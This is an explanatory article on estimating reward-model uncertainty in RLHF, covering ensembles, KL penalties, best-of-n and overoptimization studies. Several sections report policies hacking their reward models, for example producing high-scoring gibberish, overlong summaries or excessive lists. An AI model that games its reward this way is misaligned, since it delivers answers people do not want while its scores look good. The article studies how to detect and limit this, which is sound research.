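# Estimating the uncertainty of reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

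## What a reward model is and how it can be uncertain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a neural network, the reward model, to those choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would prefer that answer. The developers then train a language model, called the policy, to give answers that score well. The reward model scores these answers in place of people, who could never judge every answer that the training produces.

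The reward model is trained on a limited sample of human choices, and some of its scores are wrong. Training a policy to raise its score tends to lead it to answers with wrong scores. Uncertainty estimation pairs each score with a second number, which should be large where the score is likely to be wrong. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) proposed using this number to make the policy's training more cautious and to choose which comparisons to send to human labellers.

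### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

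In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built a reward model by adding a final layer with a single output, the reward r, to a language model that could already summarise. They trained it to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the human choices. For each pair, the loss is 0.31 when the chosen summary's reward is 1 higher than the rejected one's and 1.31 when it is 1 lower, so training raises the chosen summary's reward and lowers the rejected one's.

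This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant, such as 5, to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted choice. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, fixed the constant by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt and from model to model. Two reward models may therefore give the same answer very different scores and still predict identical choices. A measure of disagreement between reward models has to use differences in reward or fix the constants first.

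Other differences between reward models matter a great deal. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters can fit tens of thousands of comparisons in many ways. Suppose the longer summaries in the training data were usually better because they covered more of the original. One network might learn to reward coverage and another to reward length. The two would rank nearly every pair in the data the same way, but would give different scores to a long summary that covers almost nothing in the original.

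Eisenstein and colleagues showed how common this is. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of sixteen answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, on both Reddit summaries and assistant dialogue. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since several of the sixteen may be about equally good. During reinforcement learning, however, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers agreed less and less as the policy moved from its starting point. This growing disagreement is harder to dismiss, and the held-out accuracies had not revealed it.

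### Ignorance and noise

A reward model can be unsure about a comparison for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give an example of each. Nobody can do better than 50% at predicting whether a fair coin will land heads. Someone who knows no Swahili may also be at 50% on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but they could find out from a dictionary.

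In preference data, the randomness comes from the labellers. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If people choose A over B with probability p, two of them agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), so this agreement rate implies an average label variance p(1 − p) of about 0.137. That is more than half the variance of a fair coin toss, 0.25, which is the highest a label can have. The noise probably varies from pair to pair.

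The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that adding an input feature can make irreducible uncertainty reducible. For example, if one labeller consistently prefers short answers, a reward model that receives only the prompt and the answers can't separate that preference from noise, but it could learn the preference if it also received the labeller's identity. The usual convention is to hold the inputs fixed and call uncertainty aleatoric if more labels of the same kind would not reduce it.

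Now take five reward models fitted to the same task. Such a group is an ensemble, the commonest tool for estimating epistemic uncertainty. Each model gives a probability that people will prefer A to B, and the label is 1 if they do and 0 if they do not. A standard identity, which *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, applies to preferences, splits the variance of the label in two:

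total variance = variance of the models' probabilities + average of p(1 − p)

The first term is the disagreement between the models, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. The second is the average label noise the models predict.

Suppose that all five models output 0.5. The total variance is 0.25, and because the models do not differ, all of it is noise. By the ensemble's estimate, a labeler is equally likely to prefer either response, so one more label for the pair would add very little information.

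Suppose instead that the outputs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean is still 0.5 and the total uncertainty is still 0.25. Four of the outputs are now 0.4 from the mean, so the variance across the five is 4 × 0.16 / 5 = 0.128. The predicted noise is 0.09 for each of those four and 0.25 for the middle one, an average of 0.122. Slightly more than half of the total uncertainty is now disagreement between the models about a fact that people could settle.

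The average is 0.5 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Calibrating the average does not solve this problem. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that people choose the first answer in 70% of the pairs to which it gives 70%. Suppose a model gives an average of 0.5 to each of a hundred pairs. That average is perfectly calibrated if people are evenly split over every pair. It is also perfectly calibrated if everybody prefers the first answer in fifty of the pairs and the second answer in the other fifty, and the model cannot tell which are which. Only in the second case does the model have something left to learn, which is the answer people prefer in each pair. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) makes the general point that a calibrated model can still err within any group of inputs it cannot tell apart, as long as the errors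 cancel, and that those errors are epistemic.

Asking two people about each pair would tell the two worlds apart, because they would agree half the time in the first and always in the second. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) develops this idea into a theory, in which several independent labels for the same example allow a check of how a predictor splits its uncertainty between noise and ignorance. This check isn't possible with only one label per pair.

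The same thought experiment shows a weakness in the five-model calculation. If all five models lack the information that distinguishes the fifty pairs from the other fifty, all five will output 0.5, and the formula will count the whole 0.25 as noise. Disagreement between models reveals only the ignorance they do not share. Only experiments can show how much of the total that is.

The standard Bradley-Terry setting assumes that the reward is a fixed number and all the randomness lies in the label, so a spread of rewards across models is epistemic. *RewardUQ* notes that some reward models instead predict a mean and a variance for the reward. That variance represents noise, so a large variance may mean only that people's preferences differ.

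### Training against the reward model

In the second stage of RLHF the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers rarely use the bare score. The reward in Stiennon and colleagues' work, for an answer y to a prompt x, was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

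where π is the policy, π₀ the model from which it started, and β a number that the developers choose. An answer that the policy has become twenty times as likely to give costs 3β, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The average of this log ratio over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and its unit is the nat. Hence the name KL penalty.

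The KL penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and close to the kind the reward model was trained on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used one, and Gleave and Irving cite a run from that paper without the penalty, in which the policy learned to produce gibberish with a high reward. But the penalty doesn't account for where the reward model is wrong, so it penalizes a step towards a better answer as much as an equally large step towards an exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues object that developers want the policy to move away from its starting point wherever they can be confident of an improvement.

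Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 answers and 5.9 nats for 1,000. Researchers like the method because they can measure how much optimization they apply and have no training run to tune.

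### Overoptimization

Either method can go too far. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies under weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, people liked them less while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. Training past the point at which a higher score still means a better answer is called overoptimization, or reward hacking.

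Drawing such curves in detail from human judgements would be too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and measured the gold score as the optimization progressed.

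The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gain and β (unrelated to the penalty's β) the decline. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were little better than chance.

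Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to the policy moving outside the region that the proxy's training data covered, because relations such as "longer is better" stop holding there. If the proxy were just the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting on it would raise the gold score more slowly, but the gold score would not fall. If the gold score and the noise had equal variances, for example, half of each gain in proxy score would be a gain in gold score.

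The set-up supports the view that the problem is epistemic. The gold model always marked its higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the labels contained no randomness, but the proxies still made errors. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

A KL penalty did not solve the problem in these experiments. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. It may be more similar to the proxies than people are to a reward model, and it leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in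 *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, made the setup more realistic by flipping 25% of the labels, in line with the disagreement that earlier studies had found among human annotators.

An obvious remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model. On Gao and colleagues' formula, and under some simplifying assumptions, the gain from splitting the same distance into k rounds is proportional to log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. It adds that methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, deteriorate similarly at high KL. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), the policy exploited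 a proxy trained only on a stronger expert model's numerical scores within 200 steps of reinforcement learning in every round, even though each update realigned the proxy with the expert. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback held up much better.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the loss from optimizing a proxy in place of the gold reward depends on the proxy's mean squared error and on the inverse of the KL penalty's weight. The proof assumes that the proxy's errors average to zero, which would be false if the proxy systematically favored long answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how large a KL divergence a developer should allow, given the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Both papers treat reliability as a single quantity for the whole reward model, whereas an uncertainty estimate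 for each answer would allow finer control.

### Two tasks for an uncertainty estimate

The first task of an uncertainty estimate is to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, for instance through a penalty on uncertain rewards. Answers that exploit these errors lie far from the training data, and optimization has selected them for their high scores, so good performance on ordinary held-out pairs is weak evidence that the estimate will work. The estimate must also be the right size, in addition to ranking answers correctly by uncertainty. If the penalty is too small, the policy still gains from exploiting errors, and a large penalty on every unfamiliar answer would hold the policy back from real improvements, much as a heavy KL penalty does.

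The second task is to make good use of limited labelling time. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take more than four years of full-time work. In active learning, the algorithm chooses which comparisons people label. The uncertainty estimate only has to rank the unlabelled pairs by how much their labels would improve the reward model, so multiplying every estimate by ten would not change the choice. But the estimate does have to separate noise from ignorance. A ranking by total uncertainty gives both five-model examples the same score, 0.25, and could use half the labelling time on pairs whose labels are random.

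## Building an ensemble and testing whether its disagreement predicts error

The simplest way to build an ensemble of reward models is to train the same model several times. The ensemble's disagreement is useful only if it tends to be larger where its predictions are wrong. Gleave and Irving built such an ensemble for comparisons between summaries and used its disagreement to choose which comparisons to label. When this brought no benefit, they measured how well the disagreement tracked the ensemble's errors.

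### From one pretrained model to many reward models

Gleave and Irving started from small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model. Their main model had 417 million parameters, and some experiments used models with 117 million or 1.3 billion. They made each member of the ensemble in four steps:

1. Copy the weights of the pretrained model.
2. Replace its final layer with a randomly initialised layer that outputs one number, the reward.
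3. Give each training comparison a weight of 0 or 2, with equal probability, and keep these weights for the whole of training.
4. Fine-tune the entire network on the weighted comparisons.

Because of the random weights, each member learns from a different half of the data, and any two members share about half of their comparisons. Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so the members can also differ in every layer. For a new pair of summaries, each member gives a probability that people will prefer the first. The variance of these probabilities is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

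### A trial of label selection

The trial used the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Gleave and Irving hid the labels of the 92,858 training comparisons and let an algorithm reveal 4,096 of them. For each label, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one. They tried four rules for picking:

- Random selection takes any of the 16.
- Uncertainty sampling takes the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.
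- Thompson sampling picks one member of the ensemble at random and takes the candidate to which that member gives the highest reward.
- Maximum variance takes the comparison on which the members' probabilities vary most.

Over five random seeds, none of the other three rules significantly outperformed random selection. This held with both 1,024 and 4,096 labels, and on summaries of both news articles and Reddit posts.

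Uncertainty sampling ranks pairs by total uncertainty, including noise. Gleave and Irving suspect that it failed because the noise in this dataset varies widely between pairs and is often large enough to obscure the epistemic part. Thompson sampling is designed to find high-reward options, so there is no particular reason to expect it to improve accuracy across all comparisons. The result for maximum variance is more surprising, because that rule is meant to ignore the noise.

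A similar rule had worked before. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The algorithm generated ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which three reward predictors varied most. By Gleave and Irving's count, this made learning more sample-efficient in about three quarters of the tasks, but Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and noted that it made performance worse in some tasks. When they compared it with random selection, a program rather than people labelled the clips, using the task's true reward. These labels had none of the noise of human choices between summaries, so each well-chosen label was more informative.

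The summary trial also had little room to show a benefit. Even when Gleave and Irving trained the 417-million-parameter model on all 92,858 comparisons, it correctly predicted only 61.8% of the test labels (95% confidence interval ±3 percentage points), about twelve points above the 50% expected from guessing. Training on 4,096 randomly chosen labels would already have produced some of that gain. With five seeds, an improvement of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed.

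Gleave and Irving name two further limits. Summarisation is a narrow task, so a random sample may already cover most of what there is to learn. The pool of summary pairs was fixed, and an algorithm that could generate new pairs might find more informative ones.

### Comparing variance with known error

The null result may have occurred because the uncertainty estimates were poor, because the rules made bad use of good estimates, or because the comparisons were all about equally informative. To examine the estimates on their own, Gleave and Irving needed the true probability behind each label. They trained a reward model, the oracle, on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then sampled new labels from those probabilities and trained an ensemble on part of the relabelled data.

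For each test pair, they measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its predicted probabilities and the oracle's. They then computed the Spearman rank correlation between this error and the variance across members. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by variance gave the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

The correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, variance explained at most 13% of the variation in error. If error and variance are roughly jointly normal, this correlation means that when two pairs are compared, the pair with the higher variance has the larger error about 62% of the time, versus 50% by chance. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, even on the news summaries.

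Gleave and Irving's extrapolation that an ensemble of thousands might be good enough looks optimistic. A variance computed from 3 normally distributed values has a standard error as large as the variance itself, while with 42 values the standard error is about 22% of the variance. Most of the sampling noise is therefore gone by 42 members, and adding thousands more would mainly measure the same disagreement more precisely. Larger networks improved the correlation modestly. Reweighting the data seemed to help a little, but the difference was within the margin of error.

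Like Gao and colleagues' gold model, the oracle was an imperfect substitute for human judges. Any mistake it shared with the ensemble counted as correct, so the correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error could be even lower if people judged the error.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) found a somewhat stronger signal. It trained five preference models, which take both answers together and output a probability, and compared their average prediction with an oracle's choice. Accuracy was 92.0% on the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance and fell steadily to 59.4% on the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen wrong prediction had higher variance than a randomly chosen correct one 67% of the time.

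Some of that signal may come from how close the comparison is. A small change in the difference between two rewards moves the predicted probability much more near 50% than near 95%. Suppose the members' reward differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. Their probabilities then have a standard deviation of about 0.12 if the mean difference is 0, but only about 0.02 if it is 3. Close comparisons therefore tend to have high variance, and reward models also get them wrong most often. A single model's predicted probability would identify many of the same pairs without an ensemble.

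### Shared pretraining

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members of their ensemble were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but this also leaves the members little room to differ. If the pretrained model represents a long, empty summary and a long, thorough one in nearly the same way, every member starts with that similarity, and a new final layer does little to remove it. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller models separately, or building uncertainty into pretraining.

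Their experiments could not test this explanation because the members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later varied the pretraining seed and found that the resulting ensembles were indeed more robust.

There is also evidence from language modelling. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small models that shared the early part of their training and then continued separately on the same data in different orders. They measured the members' disagreement by how far the ensemble's prediction loss fell below the average member's. Compared with fully independent training runs, the fraction of disagreement lost was approximately

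0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Sharing half of training therefore removes about 63% of the disagreement, and sharing 90% removes about 82%. Members that trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights on top of a frozen network, disagreed a half to a quarter as much as members that updated every weight from the same checkpoint. These figures come from models trained to predict the next word or character. Reward models switch to a new task and get new final layers when they stop sharing training, so the exact percentages may differ for them, but the direction of the effect supports the diagnosis.

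Forcing the members to disagree is not an easy remedy. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized agreement during training, disagreement rose, but mostly because the individual members became worse.

Shared pretraining doesn't always prevent useful label selection. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) obtained gains from both ensembles and dropout when fine-tuning BERT, an earlier language model, on standard classification tasks. Their preferred method, which adds a small network called an epinet to a single pretrained model, needed half as many labels to match training on unselected data. The noisy labels and the limited room for improvement therefore probably contributed to the null result on summaries, along with the shared starting point.

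### Different scores, same preference

The variance of the ensemble's predicted preference probabilities is suitable for choosing between comparisons. A penalty during reinforcement learning applies to one answer at a time, so it must be based on disagreement about that answer's reward. This is hard to measure because the Bradley-Terry model determines rewards only up to an additive constant, so ensemble members can give the same answer different rewards even when they predict the same preferences.

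Suppose one reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them 12 and 11. Both differences are 1, so the models make the same prediction, but their scores for each answer are 10 apart. A penalty based on the spread of scores would treat both answers as highly uncertain. The minimum and the median of the scores are equally misleading when each model adds its own constant to its scores.

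Subtracting each model's average score over a whole dataset would not be enough, because the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues instead add a term to the training loss for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + η [r(chosen) + r(rejected)]²

The first part is the usual loss. The second pulls the sum of the two rewards towards zero, and a small positive number η sets how strongly. In the example, the sums are 3 and 23. Lowering the first model's scores by 1.5 and the second's by 11.5 brings both sums to zero without changing either difference. Both models then score the answers 0.5 and −0.5, so they no longer appear to disagree.

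If people have compared three answers to the same prompt with one another, all three sums can be zero only if all three rewards are zero. A large η would then shrink real differences between the answers, so it is better to keep η small. The term fixes the constants only on the training prompts, so some drift between models may remain on new ones.

*RewardUQ* calls this centring step crucial and says practitioners often overlook it. However, its search over training settings selected a weight of zero for some models, so the drift is not always harmful.

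### Choosing an estimator

Fine-tuning many complete copies of a large model is expensive, and researchers have developed cheaper estimators. *RewardUQ* compared four:

- An ensemble of multilayer heads runs one frozen language model and passes its output to 20 small networks, each of which predicts a reward. A penalty keeps each head near its own random starting point, to preserve some diversity.
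- An ensemble of LoRA adapters trains eight sets of additional weights, which adjust every layer of the shared language model.
- Dropout trains one model and then scores each answer 20 times, switching off a different random part of the model's final representation each time. The reward comes from a language model trained directly on comparisons: it is proportional to the log of how much more likely the answer has become than under the starting model.
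- A Bayesian linear head uses one frozen language model and one linear layer, and calculates the uncertainty from a formula.

For the last method, let z be the embedding, the list of numbers with which the frozen model represents a prompt and answer. The reward is r = θᵀz, where θ is a list of learned weights. Before seeing any data, the method assumes that each weight is normally distributed around zero with variance 1/λ. After training, the uncertainty is

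u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers, and I is the identity matrix. H measures how much information the comparisons provide about each direction in the embedding space.

For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers, λ = 1, and there are 99 training comparisons. In each comparison, the two answers differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An answer with embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, while an answer with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because the compared answers never differed in the second number.

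The full derivation multiplies each term in the sum by the slope of the sigmoid, which is at most 0.25. *RewardUQ* leaves this weight out because including it would require recalculating the entire sum whenever new labels changed θ. The simplified formula therefore understates the uncertainty by a factor of at least two in directions that the data cover well. Multiplying u by a constant can correct the overall scale.

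Any part of the embedding that depends only on the prompt adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to that prompt. This part cancels out of z⁺ − z⁻, so comparisons never reduce the uncertainty about the constant. The formula counts that uncertainty as uncertainty about the answer, even though the constant doesn't affect which answer people prefer. Replacing z with the difference between two answers' embeddings removes the problem.

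*RewardUQ* trained these estimators on three preference datasets, with between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and evaluated them on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. It started either from general Qwen 3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from versions that their developers had already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Each estimator gave every answer an interval around its reward, and a prediction counted as confident if the intervals of the two answers did not overlap. The main score was

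CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

where T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of those that were confident. A model with 100 correct predictions, 40 of them confident, and 10 incorrect ones, 2 of them confident, would score 0.39 − 0.07 = 0.32.

The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but fell behind the multilayer heads when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The model's size and starting point mattered most. The two methods that freeze the language model did much better when they started from an existing reward model. When they started from a general language model, they did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout, which can adapt the representation to the task. Larger models scored better, but with diminishing returns that *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

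Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found similar inconsistency on three datasets of numerical ratings. They measured each method's mean squared error on the half of the test answers to which it assigned the least uncertainty. On HelpSteer, an ensemble and dropout had nearly equal errors, at 0.433 and 0.437. The ensemble had about half of dropout's error on UltraFeedback (0.473 against 0.949), but a larger error on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.110 against 0.073). Their method, which predicts a range for each rating and adjusts its width using held-out data, had the lowest error on all three datasets. However, that range includes noise in the ratings, so a wide range does not necessarily indicate a lack of data.

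Both comparisons used fixed datasets, without training a policy against the reward models. *RewardUQ* omits this training to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of reinforcement learning. Neither comparison shows whether the same ranking would hold on a policy's answers. When 20 heads share one frozen reward model, they also share any errors in its representation, and a policy could exploit those errors while the heads agree.

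## Lowering the reward where the models disagree

During policy training, the reinforcement learning algorithm needs one number for each answer, but an ensemble gives several. The rule for combining them decides how much disagreement counts against an answer. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for k reward models with scores r₁ to rₖ:

- The mean, r̄, ignores disagreement.
- The minimum keeps only the lowest score.
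- The variance penalty is r̄ − λ × (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)², where the developers choose λ.

Suppose that five reward models score three answers, and λ is 0.5:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| C | 2.5, 2.6, 2.4, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The mean ranks A above B, while the two cautious rules rank B above A. The cautious rules prevent a mistake if the fifth model's low score for A reflects a real fault, but they reject the better answer if that score is wrong. Every rule ranks C first, even if C is a bad answer with some feature that all five models overvalue.

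Even after developers fix the members' additive constants, the variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ that suits one set of reward models may be far too large for another.

### A test with a simulated judge

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model setup, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of people labelling pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. Each ensemble had five reward models of the same size, which was 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the initial values of the final layer and the order of the data.

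In best-of-n sampling, the researchers tested up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter members, neither cautious rule showed any overoptimization, whether the labels were clean or had 25% flipped at random. The mean also showed none with clean labels, but with noisy ones its gold score eventually fell. With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single model's. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75% according to the paper's results section, or 70% according to its abstract. A reward has no natural zero, so these percentages depend on where the scale starts, and the shape of the curves is better evidence.

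In policy training without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, removing it required a weight of 0.2, and the resulting policy had a much lower gold score. The ensemble thus let the policy move further from its starting point before the reward became unreliable.

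The members' disagreement during training helps to explain this. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained against the mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. A policy that trains against the mean drifts towards answers on which the members' scores differ more. The penalty trains the policy to produce low variance, so low variance under it doesn't prove that the answers are good, and the gold score provides an independent check.

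The gains persisted with larger reward models and more data. Ensembles of four and five members did about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three.

### Human preferences and separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons instead of the gold model's labels. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare finetune ensembles, whose five members share a pretrained model, with pretrain ensembles, whose five members each come from a different pretrained model. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model.

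For Reddit summaries, each 3-billion-parameter reward model or ensemble chose the best of 64 candidates. The judge scored the pretrain ensemble's choice above a summary from the starting policy on 90% of prompts. This win rate was 87.3% for the finetune ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. On assistant dialogue, with 32 candidates, the win rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%, in the same order. This ordering fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining.

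The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less. In the 3-billion-parameter pretrain ensemble, the mean won 90% of the time on summaries, the mean minus one standard deviation 89.5%, the median 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%. The more cautious rules beat the mean on this task only with the smallest models, and by a point or less. This conflicts less than it seems to with Coste and colleagues' results, because their mean failed with small reward models, noisy labels and far more candidates. Under those conditions, one member's large overestimate is most likely to determine which candidate is chosen.

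The ensembles differed more clearly after reinforcement learning. The table gives the judge's average score for summaries from policies trained against a single reward model or the mean of an ensemble. A smaller KL weight lets the policy move further from its starting model.

| Reward model | 770M, KL weight 0.03 | 770M, KL weight 0.01 | 220M, KL weight 0.03 | 220M, KL weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
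| Single | 1.51 | 1.43 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Finetune ensemble | 1.66 | 1.56 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Pretrain ensemble | 1.85 | 2.04 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

With 770-million-parameter models, the weaker penalty improved the summaries only for the pretrain ensemble. With 220-million-parameter models, it made the summaries worse in every case, though the decline was smallest for the pretrain ensemble.

Even these results may be too favorable, because the judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models and could make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to choose between answers. Reward hacking was more common by PaLM 2's judgement than by the first judge's.

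### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the policies wrote. In the assistant data, about 8% of answers were lists, and people had preferred lists about as often as they had rejected them. After training against a pretrain ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, but the policy's were far longer than typical summaries in the data. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which leave less to get wrong. Policies trained against individual ensemble members showed the same patterns.

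An ensemble can miss such errors because networks with the same architecture and training data tend to extrapolate the same trends far from the data, even though the data doesn't constrain their predictions there. Small differences in fit do produce visible disagreement near the data, especially on close comparisons.

A toy example shows how little the cautious rules may then help. Suppose that, for summaries of one to three sentences, each extra sentence improves the summary by about one point, but that summaries get worse after the third sentence. Three reward models learn slopes of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points per sentence and apply them at any length. They disagree about how good a long summary is, but all three score longer summaries higher. The minimum score is 0.9 times the number of sentences, so it keeps rising with length. The variance of the scores is 0.0067 times the square of the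 number of sentences, so with a variance penalty of λ = 0.5 the penalised score does eventually fall, but only after 150 sentences.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the limit in general terms. Write each model's error as c + uᵢ, where c is common to all k models and the uᵢ are independent of c and of one another, with equal variance. Then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

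expected variance across members = Var(u) × (k − 1)/k

If the models' common error and each model's own error both have variance 1, averaging five models instead of using one lowers the error variance from 2 to 1.2, and averaging a thousand would lower it only to about 1. The expected disagreement among the five is 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if the common error had variance 10.

No method that uses only the models' scores can detect an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary amount to the true quality of each answer and subtracting the same amount from every model's error. The scores stay the same, so they cannot be used to determine which version is true. That requires outside evidence, such as fresh human labels or an exact check of the answer.

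They also ran a small test in which five evaluator models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer 12 times, while selecting by the minimum score or with an uncertainty penalty gave one 13 times each. Using all five models raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model.

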